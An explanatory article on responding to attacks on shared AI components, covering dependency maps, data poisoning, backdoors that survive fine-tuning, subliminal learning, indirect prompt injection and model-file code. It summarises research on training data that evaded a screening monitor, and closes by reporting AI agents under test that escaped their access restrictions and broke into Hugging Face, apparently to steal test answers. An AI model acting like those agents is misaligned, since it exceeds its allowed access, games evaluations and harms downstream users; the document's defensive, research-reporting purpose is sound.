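# Responding to attacks on AI systems and tracing compromised datasets and models

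## Why a compromised dataset or model can endanger many AI systems

An AI system is software that relies on at least one trained model for part of its work, such as answering customers' questions or screening loan applications. Most organisations build one by downloading a model that somebody else trained, adapting it with data that other projects also use, and running it with publicly available software packages. Each of these is a component, which means anything that goes into an AI system or that the system uses while it runs. A popular component is used in many systems, so an attacker who tampers with it may affect all of them without breaking into any.

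Organisations deal with such attacks through incident response, the branch of computer security concerned with attacks that have happened or look imminent. They need two important documents in place before an attack: a response plan, which sets out who does what when somebody suspects an attack, and a dependency map, which records, as a graph, which systems use which components and how. When staff hear that a dataset is unsafe, they can use the map to list the systems at risk immediately instead of having to ask around.

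### The parts of an AI system

*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu for Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment, where developers make and adjust the model, and an operation environment, where the model runs inside an application.

An AI model learns patterns from training data, such as text, images or records. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A language model's first and largest round of training, called pre-training, uses text from all over the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to make the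 best use of the computing power used to train it. Few developers can afford training on that scale, so most start from a base model, a trained model that others adapt for their own use. They either download it as a file or rent access to it online.

Developers usually adapt a base model by fine-tuning, an additional, much shorter round of training on examples of the intended task. They either change the base model's weights or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that attaches to the base model. Both methods produce a derived model, which other developers can adapt in turn.

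The application around the model adds more parts. It has a prompt, which contains standing instructions describing the model's job. It may fetch documents from a company's files or the web and give them to the model along with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It may also give the model tools, such as access to a database or an email account. Ordinary software packages load the model and pass data around, and everything runs on the organisation's own machines or a hosting company's. Kiribuchi and colleagues also allow for a feedback loop, since many systems collect data while they operate and send it back for further training, so something a user types today may be training data next month.

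Different organisations often supply the parts of an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a common pattern in generative AI in which one company collects data or trains a model, another deploys it and a third builds the application. In this pattern, a small number of base models support a wide range of products. Teams within an organisation also reuse one another's document collections, prompts and fine-tuning data.

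Suppose an insurer has three AI systems: a claims assistant that answers customers, a drafting tool that writes letters for staff, and a fraud screen that scores incoming claims. The assistant and the drafting tool run on the same base model, while the drafting tool and the fraud screen were both trained on the insurer's archive of old claims. If an attacker has altered the archive, the drafting tool and the fraud screen are at risk, but the assistant is not. If the base model is compromised instead, the assistant and the drafting tool are at risk, but the fraud screen is not. Nobody could identify the affected systems just by knowing what each one does or which department runs it.

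### Altered components, stolen components and malicious code

Definitions of an attack on an AI system differ in scope. Marcus Comiter, in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defined one as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. This excludes theft, since a stolen model still works. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, use a wider working definition from a US government playbook. It covers anything that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information on them. Their examples include model theft, data poisoning and the compromise of a supplier. They distinguish these from harm caused by misuse or malfunction when nobody has attacked the AI, as when a criminal asks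 a model for help or a model invents facts. The wider definition suits this subject better, because the theft of a shared component can endanger every system that uses it.

An attack can spread to many AI systems when it compromises a component they share. An attacker can do this by altering the component, stealing it, or hiding malicious code in a file. Other attacks don't compromise any component. In Comiter's opening example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a driverless car's model mistake it for a green light.

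In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes training data or stored documents so that a system behaves as the attacker wants. Comiter gives the simplified example of a face recognition system that should admit Alice and reject Bob. If an attacker replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, the finished system lets Bob in. Attackers can sometimes change the data without breaking into anything. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put up different content for the next person who downloads the dataset. An intruder can also edit a model's weights or replace the whole model file, and checking the training data would not reveal either change.

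Altered models are hard to spot. The attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input, called the trigger. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Comiter adds that even when a model fails, its owners may be unable to tell whether someone has tampered with it or it just performs poorly.

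Altered documents can cause harm even when no model is trained on them. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so if an attacker writes instructions into a web page or file that an application later retrieves, the model may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It gives a shared document collection some of the reach of a shared dataset, because every application that uses the collection can retrieve the planted text.

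Stealing a dataset or model does not change the systems that use it, but it can help the thief prepare attacks on them. An attacker with a copy of a model can use textbook methods to compute inputs that will fool it. An attacker with only the training data can train a substitute model and develop attacks on that, and Comiter cites research showing that such attacks carry over easily to the original. The theft of one dataset can thus make every model trained on it easier to attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe how attackers can get much the same information without a break-in, by sending a model many questions and inferring its workings from the answers. Their guide excludes the plain theft of model files as a matter for conventional security, but a response plan must cover it, because the systems that share a model face the same danger however the attacker obtained the copy.

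Malicious code in a model file targets the computer, and the model itself may be sound. Some model file formats can hold program instructions alongside the weights, and a computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. Kiribuchi and colleagues list distributing such files as a way to take over the whole system, and they do not limit this to any kind of model. They also note that an attacker who has taken over the system can then mount any other attack. For example, the code might copy a company's datasets or alter models stored on the same machine. Retraining the model does not fix this, so the organisation has to treat the case as an intrusion into its computers.

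### The stages of incident response

Security teams usually divide incident response into stages. They prepare by writing a response plan and often playbooks, each giving the steps for one kind of attack. They detect problems and work out whether they are attacks. They contain the damage, for instance by taking a system offline, then remove what the attacker left behind and restore normal service. Afterwards they use what they learned to revise their preparations. NIST's earlier guidance drew these stages as a circle. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their newer version therefore makes preparation part of an organisation's everyday management of security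 risk, and has staff pass on lessons as soon as they find them, even during an incident.

Shared components make containment harder. In an ordinary break-in, investigators can follow the intruder from one machine to the next, but a poisoned dataset leaves no such trail. The systems at risk are those trained on it, perhaps years earlier and in another department, and the attacker may not know they exist.

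### Comiter's 2019 proposal

The idea of preparing a map for this situation goes back to Comiter, who was a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard and a fellow of its Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs. He wanted regulators to set up "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules companies follow when handling card payments. The programmes would be compulsory for government uses of AI and for private uses where an attack could severely harm the public. Most of the requirements aim to make attacks more difficult, for example by making it the default not to share the data behind critical systems, but two deal with attacks that succeed anyway.

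To prepare an attack response plan, operators would work out how an attacker is most likely to use their system and decide beforehand how to respond. A social network that can no longer trust its automatic filters might send more material to human reviewers. Comiter gives the example of videos of the 2019 mass shooting in New Zealand. Facebook's algorithms automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company had to use other techniques for the remaining 300,000. An armed force's plan should put early detection first, so that technicians can immediately replace or retrain compromised systems. Some plans would also involve the police, who would need to know that odd marks on a road sign may be an attack and to send officers immediately.

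The other requirement is "rapid shared vulnerability mapping". Each organisation would document which components its AI systems have in common and include the result in its response plan. The mapping is "rapid" because the organisation does this work in advance, so once one component is compromised, finding the other compromised systems should take no additional analysis. For example, if a training dataset proves to be compromised, administrators could consult a map of which systems used the same datasets and know immediately which other systems need attention.

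Comiter expected such overlaps to be common because data is easy to move and copy, reusing it saves money and trouble, and shared tools and models simplify operations. His most developed example is the military. Collections of labelled aerial images take a great deal of time and money to prepare, so there is strong pressure to share them across branches and applications, and one compromised collection then endangers every system that depends on it. Poisoned data compromises the models later trained on it, and even if an attacker only copies the data, every model trained on it becomes easier to fool. He saw a similar risk in industries where many companies rent the same model from one supplier. The supplier can afford better defences than its customers could separately, but a successful attack reaches all of them. Where each company builds its own model from its own data, as most makers of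 driverless cars did in 2019, a breach affects fewer systems.

Comiter based this argument on incentives and supported it with a US Department of Defense statement that its AI work would rest on shared data, tools and libraries. He did not count how many systems actually shared components, or describe how to build a map and keep it up to date. Since then, developers have begun producing AI bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, which provide some of the information needed for such a map. Guidance on responding to attacks on AI has also appeared, and in May 2026 Raunak and Cihon announced plans to update NIST's incident response practices for such attacks.

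### Exposed systems and affected systems

The map can show only that a system might be compromised, so the promise that no further analysis will be necessary holds only in part. Comiter's wording obscures this by using terms for different conditions interchangeably. In the passage on military datasets, he calls the applications built on hacked data "potentially compromised". He then defines the map as a way to determine which other systems "are compromised", and two sentences later he calls the same systems "vulnerable".

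An exposed system is one with a path in the dependency map to a compromised component. An affected system is an exposed system in which somebody has confirmed the harmful code, data or behaviour. Investigators can look up the exposed systems if the map is complete, but they have to examine each one to find out whether it is affected. Often it won't be. The developers may have downloaded their copy before the attacker changed it, used only a part of the dataset that the attacker left alone, or stored a malicious file without opening it. Nelson and colleagues make a similar distinction for general security practice between an adverse event, which is anything with a negative consequence, and an incident. They note that deciding whether an adverse event is an incident often takes additional analysis.

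Suppose the imaginary insurer discovers in June that someone altered its claims archive in March. The map shows two exposed systems, the drafting tool and the fraud screen. The training records show that the fraud screen was trained on a copy made in January, so this alteration cannot have reached it. The drafting tool was fine-tuned in April and may well have learned whatever the attacker planted, but until someone tests it, the insurer knows only that it was exposed.

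Confusing exposed systems with affected ones can cause harm in either direction. An organisation that treats every exposed system as affected will shut down sound services, and with a widely used base model that could mean most of what it runs. One that waits for proof may leave a backdoor in service for months, because a model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests, so a clean result is weak evidence that it has none. When training data has been stolen, the system trained on it contains nothing harmful to find, so inspection cannot take it out of the exposed group. It may stay there until its developers replace the model or an attacker uses the stolen data.

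## What passes from a compromised component to the systems built on it

After the dependency map identifies the exposed systems, investigators must decide which to examine first and what to look for, based on how the compromise spreads. Malicious code harms the computer that opens the file, for example, while a backdoor in a base model can reach products whose developers never handled the original. A compromise can spread by six routes, and one incident can involve several. Code hidden in a model file might alter a dataset on the same machine, and that dataset might then poison models in other departments.

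Experiments on backdoors and poisoning usually measure the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that make the model respond as the attacker intended. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than current commercial ones, so their results show which conditions matter but not how likely an attack is to succeed on any particular system.

### Malicious code in a model file

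Pickle, a Python format that developers have used for AI models for years, is one of the file formats that can run code when opened. It stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, and anyone who makes a pickle file can add their own instructions. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the model's numerical weights and a plain description of them. A model downloaded in safetensors format can still be unsafe, because a model with an unusual design may come with its own Python program for loading it. If the user lets that program run, it can do whatever an attacker wrote into it, even if the weights are harmless.

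Kiribuchi and colleagues call this code injection. They found equivalents in MITRE ATLAS, a US research organisation's public catalogue of attacks on AI, but none in NIST's taxonomy. An organisation that bases its playbooks on the taxonomy alone may therefore leave out code injection.

Malicious code in a model file doesn't normally carry over when developers adapt the model. Fine-tuning software reads the weights into memory and later writes them to a new file, without copying the instructions from the old one. The new file can still be dangerous if the developers also copied the original loading program, or if the malicious code tampered with the training while it ran. Converting a suspect file to a numbers-only format also leaves out the code, but the converter may have to open the file first, which runs the code, so staff should do this only on an isolated machine.

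The list of computers that opened the file therefore matters more here than the list of derived models. Suppose the insurer's base model came with malicious code. A server that holds an unopened copy is unharmed, but if somebody tried the model on a laptop for ten minutes and then deleted it, the attacker may have obtained passwords to everything else the insurer runs. A dependency map that covers only finished AI systems would not include that laptop.

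### A backdoor in a base model's weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can erase a backdoor by accident. Whether it does depends largely on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the later training consists of. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three backdoored language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Most versions of the backdoor made the model refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared.

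They then did what an unsuspecting customer might do. They first fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, which should give it a good chance of unlearning the backdoor. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on programming and mathematics problems, with some clean reviews mixed in so that it would not forget its original task. These are the attack success rates for a LLaMA model with about a billion weights:

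| How the researchers planted the backdoor | At release | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, with a fixed trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Poisoned data, with a trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Poisoned data, with a trigger chosen to withstand later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

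The rare-word trigger lasted longest in the smallest model, where it still worked 70% of the time after training on clean reviews, but training on programming and mathematics brought it below 30% there too. The trigger designed to last worked at least 99% of the time in all three models after both rounds. Cui and colleagues chose its words so that the weight changes that make the model better at judging reviews also strengthen the backdoor, which means a customer who keeps the model good at reviews also keeps the backdoor.

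Leaving the reviews out of the second round weakened even this backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate fell to 67%, which is still dangerous, and accuracy on film reviews dropped from 94% to 81%. Either mixing the reviews back in or freezing part of the weights during training returned the success rate to 100%. A derived model is therefore more likely to have lost this kind of backdoor if it has also lost some of the base model's skills.

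In Cui and colleagues' own results, backdoors inserted by direct editing are an exception to their conclusion that ordinary backdoors fade with further training. These backdoors were weaker at release, with success rates between 49% and 69%, but they still worked 51% to 55% of the time after both rounds, although nobody had designed them to last.

A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by the length of the input, that makes a model reveal its standing instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

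Less is known about backdoors that enter during pre-training, because developers usually then train the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) found that continued pre-training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether such a backdoor would survive this later training, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive. One team found that backdoors planted during pre-training survived safety training in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but had not planted theirs during pre-training.

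An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the base model remains in the file and may still work. Training the adapter could weaken the backdoor's effect, but detaching the adapter restores the original model with its backdoor. The adapter itself may also be compromised. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into adapters of every size they tried. Developers who download such an adapter and attach it to a clean model add the backdoor to that model. Inspection may miss the backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model review summaries of weight changes, and it found none of the backdoors in adapters.

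Developers also merge models, often by averaging their weights, and compress them, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. Neither process is designed to remove backdoors. Averaging may weaken a backdoor, and rounding can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so a test of the parent model is weak evidence about a merged or compressed copy. The fine-tuning experiments did not measure how often backdoors survive either process. Investigators should treat such copies as exposed until they test them directly.

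### Poisoned data used in several training runs

When several teams train on the same poisoned dataset, the team that adds the most clean data is not necessarily the safest, according to experiments by Souly and colleagues. They pre-trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest received either half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. They counted the backdoor as successful if a model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

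A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. In the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When the number of poisoned examples stayed constant, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's online service, so fine-tuning a hosted model instead of a downloaded one does not avoid the problem.

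Responders should therefore estimate how many poisoned examples each training run included, regardless of their share of the data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned documents. A team that trained on a random half of it used about 500 of them, which would have been more than enough in the pre-training experiment. A team that trained on a random twentieth used about 50, which would probably have been too few. But the threshold of 250 applies to one simple backdoor, and other behaviours may need more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

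Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were bare lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

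Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training tends to link the German to the task, which fills most of each example, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name to account for it.

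Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, which predicts the strength of the backdoor, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. *c* is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula cannot explain why about 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to plant the backdoor in another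 model, Gemma 3 4B, with no clean data.

The effect also appears outside language models. Clarke and colleagues took a small program that recognises handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled as a 7. The program then mistook only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

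A dataset that did no harm in one system can plant a backdoor in another, depending on the other training data. That data usually has to resemble the poisoned data, but the match need not be close. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its work under a prompt that told it to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers, ones its developers would not want, to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the same prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks were added to the training data, and to 9.7% when a general collection of instructions was added instead.

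Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments but a great deal in Clarke and colleagues'. This is probably because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents showed the unwanted behaviour immediately after an unusual trigger, which left little doubt that the two were linked. Clarke and colleagues' number lists were ambiguous until clean data was added. Both teams found that too few poisoned examples had no effect. Even with 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to affect Qwen3-8B.

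### Training data written by a compromised model

Developers often use an existing model, the teacher, to write training data for a new model, the student. This practice, called distillation, lets a compromised teacher influence a student even if the two share no training data. For example, screening the number lists for German would have found none, yet training on them passed on the habit of answering in German.

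Alex Cloud and colleagues had earlier demonstrated this effect, which they named subliminal learning, with a teacher that preferred owls and passed the preference to a student through unrelated data. They found that it occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same initial weights. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's output contains slight statistical traces of how its weights differ from the original, and that training on this output shifts the student's weights in a similar direction. That shift would reproduce the behaviour only if the student had started from the same weights.

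Responders therefore need to know the base model of both the teacher and the student. Suppose the insurer's drafting tool has a backdoor, and staff trained two new models on letters it wrote. A model built on the same base as the drafting tool may have acquired the backdoor through letters that look ordinary. Subliminal learning should not affect a model built on an unrelated base.

Clarke and colleagues report that other researchers have since used subliminal learning to pass on backdoors and a tendency to cheat in tool-use tasks. In one study they describe, taking a quarter of the data from an unaffected teacher almost eliminated the transfer. That is not a dependable defence, because Clarke and colleagues' own experiments show that mixing in clean data can strengthen a backdoor when the poisoned examples share a trigger. Removing all the names from the number lists, and with them the trigger,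 reduced the German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried. They suggest removing tags and templates that reveal the source of data before mixing it, but they have not tested this as a defence, and an attacker may use a trigger that nobody thinks to remove.

A different base model offers no protection when the harm comes from the meaning of the text. Clarke and colleagues took outdated bird names from an 1838 book and used them as answers to requests from Michael. No model had written this data. After fine-tuning on 600 such examples and 20,000 with names still in use, two unrelated models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, answered Michael like a 19th-century person more than 70% of the time. The language model that judged the answers was found to be lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

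Harmful text can also pass screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

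The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker in this test by letting Claude practise against the monitor. An attacker without that access would probably find the task harder, and Anthropic does not rely on screening alone. Even so, data from a compromised model can pass a screen and still be unsafe, so responders should look at who or what wrote it.

### Shared documents and agent memory

Text planted in a shared document collection takes effect as soon as an application retrieves it. Vassilev and colleagues divide the results of indirect prompt injection into three groups: the application may stop working properly, produce output that serves the attacker, or reveal private information. Two applications that use the same collection may be affected differently, because they receive different questions and so retrieve different documents. An application that can send email or change records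 can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

Planted text can sway a system's answers even when it is accurate and contains no instructions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports an experiment with accurate documents that argued for one side of an issue. The researchers asked a system 210 questions, gave it five documents for each, and scored how far its answers leaned towards the planted side, with zero meaning no lean. Without a defence, the score was about 0.37. Balancing the documents for and against reduced it to 0.14, and the researchers' complete method reduced it to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

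These figures for the defences cover questions for which the software correctly identified each document's side. It mislabelled at least one document for 64 of the 210 questions. The complete method still brought the score close to zero for those 64 questions, but the result is much less certain because there are so few of them. Checking facts would not have exposed this attack, so investigators may have to look at where a group of documents came from and when they arrived.

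Deleting the planted documents stops applications from retrieving the originals, and no model weights need repair, but copies may remain. The search software usually keeps its own index of the collection, which may still contain the text. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, may also keep notes for later sessions. If it has copied a planted instruction into those notes, the instruction can keep affecting it after staff have cleaned the collection, and can reach other agents that share the same memory.

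The text can also end up in training data. If the insurer's claims assistant retrieves a planted document and repeats part of it to a customer, the conversation may enter the logs that developers later use for fine-tuning. Deleting the document then has no effect on the fine-tuned model, and investigators have to treat the logs as a poisoned dataset.

### Stolen models and datasets

An attacker who steals a component gains knowledge that may help them attack every system that uses it, although the theft itself passes nothing harmful to those systems. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how a model works, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. A thief who has the weights can prepare white-box attacks on a private computer, making as many attempts as they like without leaving anything in the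 owner's logs.

The same attacks may also work on similar models, a property researchers call transferability. Likely candidates include models fine-tuned from the same base, which share most of what they learned, and models trained on the same data. Comiter wrote in 2019 that such attacks carry over easily, before most developers started from a few large base models, so the statement doesn't establish how often they work on today's systems. That depends on how much each model differs from the stolen one and on what filters the application adds. Responders can measure it by computing attack inputs against their own copy of the stolen model and trying them on each related model.

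A stolen model can also reveal its training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues list six ways to get information about training data from a model, from working out whether it included a particular record to extracting parts of the data. Someone who steals the insurer's drafting tool may be able to recover details of old claims without access to the archive. The insurer would then have to deal with a possible breach of customers' privacy as well as a security problem.

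Changing passwords may keep the thief out, but the stolen copy becomes less useful only as the owners replace the related systems with ones different enough for attacks prepared with it to fail. Another round of fine-tuning on the same base may not make them different enough. Responders therefore have to decide which related systems could do the most harm if fooled, and replace or protect those first.

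### What to check for each route

The table lists the minimum that investigators need to establish for each exposed system. If an incident involves several routes, they should go through the checks for each route.

| Route | What survives | What a responder must check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file or its loading program | Any changes the code made to the computer, and anything it stole. The code itself rarely passes into derived models. | Which computers opened the file or ran the loading program, what the code could reach from there, and whether it altered other components |
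| Backdoor in a base model or adapter | Anything from nothing to the full backdoor, depending on how the attacker planted it and on later training | Which models derive from the component, how developers adapted each one, and how each derived model itself behaves |
| Poisoned training data | A backdoor, if the run included enough poisoned examples. Clean data may not weaken it and can strengthen it. | Which version and portion of the dataset each run used, roughly how many poisoned examples that included, and what other data went in |
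| Data written by a compromised model | Hidden traits, mainly where teacher and student share a base model, and traits that the meaning of the text conveys, whatever the base | Which model wrote the data, which base models the teacher and student started from, and which students trained on it, even if the data passed screening |
| Shared documents or agent memory | Planted text in indexes, notes, saved answers and logs, even after staff delete the original | Which applications retrieved the text and when, what they did next, and whether copies entered an agent's memory or training data |
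| Theft of a model or dataset | The attacker's ability to prepare attacks on related systems and possibly recover private data | Which systems share the stolen component, whether attacks prepared on it work on them, and what private data it could reveal |

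## How far compromised components have spread in practice

Comiter expected many AI systems to share components but had no figures to show it. Researchers have since counted some of the connections between public models, mostly on Hugging Face, a model hub with more than three million public model repositories. Several attacks in 2026 also show how organisations worked out who was exposed and how long it took them.

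### How many models share a base

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced how models depend on one another, starting from 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face in July 2025. About half of the applications listed the models they used, which gave 2,975 models to start from. A program then read each model's page to find the model it was fine-tuned from and any models that other people had made from it. By following these links, the program reached 109,211 models.

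Of these, 98,436 (90.1%) came from 161 base models, each with more than 100 derived models. Twenty-six of them had more than 1,000 each. Most chains of fine-tuning ended after one or two rounds, but the longest, which began with a language model from Cohere, had 40. Chains from two older models, GPT-2 and T5-small, had more than 15 rounds. If one of these base models were compromised, checking only the models made directly from it could miss many others.

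Applications overlapped much less in the specific models they used. More than two-thirds of the 2,975 models appeared in only one application, and even FLUX.1-dev, a popular image generator, appeared in only 64. An organisation could therefore run a different model in each of its systems without noticing that they all came from the same base model.

The 90.1% applies to this collection of models, not to Hugging Face as a whole. The program found 97% of the models by following links from the first 2,975, so it counted all the models derived from a base model, sometimes thousands, but missed models unconnected to the chosen applications. The links also depend on what uploaders wrote on their pages, which may be wrong or incomplete. The absolute numbers are more useful than the percentage. An attacker who compromised one of the 26 largest base models before other developers copied it could have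 reached more than a thousand models.

Ma and colleagues could establish very little about datasets. Only 308 applications named the data behind them. The researchers had a language model search the descriptions of applications and models for more datasets, and checked its answers by hand. They found 2,406 datasets but only 68 links between one dataset and another, probably because few developers record such links. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how far a poisoned dataset could spread.

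### Where models with security warnings turn up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced models with known security warnings to the software that uses them. They studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner the site uses, had flagged by January 2026. The warnings cover files that can run malicious code when opened, unsafe operations that start when the model runs, and backdoors built into a model's structure rather than its learned weights.

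The researchers searched GitHub, where developers publish source code, for the exact name of each flagged model. They also looked for models with a flagged model listed as their base, and for flagged models in the code of applications on Hugging Face. Some GitHub projects publish their software as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so the researchers counted those too.

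| Where flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | What the researchers found there |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Derived models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

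More than three-quarters of the flagged models did not appear in any of the code that the researchers searched, and very few had derived models. Four flagged models account for about half of the 419 derived models. YOLO11, which recognises objects in images, had the most, with 100. The largest base models in Ma and colleagues' collection had more than 1,000 derived models each, so a compromise of one of them could spread much further than a compromise of any flagged model in this study.

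Apart from a test model, the flagged model that appeared most often in code was distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Hugging Face applications, and five repositories publish container images that include it. For example, the automation tool Activepieces refers to the model in its Hugging Face plug-in and publishes container images built from that code, so its users may depend on the model without having chosen it.

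Developers had also fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 other models, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safer safetensors format. The other 20 do not necessarily contain whatever caused the original warning, because malicious code rarely passes into derived models. Nobody had scanned most of the 24, although several produced warnings about the software their files call. Nguyen and colleagues conclude only that the problem may have spread. Anyone who uses one of the 20 would have to inspect the file to find out whether it is affected.

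Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how programs open flagged models. They analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. In the patterns that recurred across these files, they found no program that checked a model's hash or origin before using it. They also examined the most common loading software more closely and found 553 places where a program opened a flagged model in the way the warning described, without a safeguard. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these places, and developers had left the safeguard out or switched it off in another 261.

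Leaving it out is now less dangerous. PyTorch, one of the main packages concerned, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since version 2.6, so some of the 261 cases may be a risk only on computers running an older version.

These figures count possible exposure, and they are too high in some ways and too low in others. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The one mentioned most often in the study, 976 times in 350 repositories, is a tiny model that Hugging Face uses to test software. A program may also name a flagged model without anyone running the program. But the researchers could not count private code, models from other hubs, names that a program assembles while it runs, or derived models whose uploaders did not name a parent. They consider their results a lower bound. That is reasonable for the number of projects that refer to flagged models, but the number in danger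 could be much smaller.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to their test. They had reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a service that OpenAI used to restrict their access. The break-in also threatened Hugging Face's users, because an intruder who can alter the models and datasets on the site can reach everyone who downloads them.

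The agents got in by uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, whose computers automatically process the datasets that users publish. On 11 July, an agent uploaded one that made the computers return private files, including access keys for other systems. A second flaw in the same process let the agents run their own commands. Much like malicious model files, these datasets compromised the computers that read them, so they could do harm without anyone training a model on them.

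According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one worker, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

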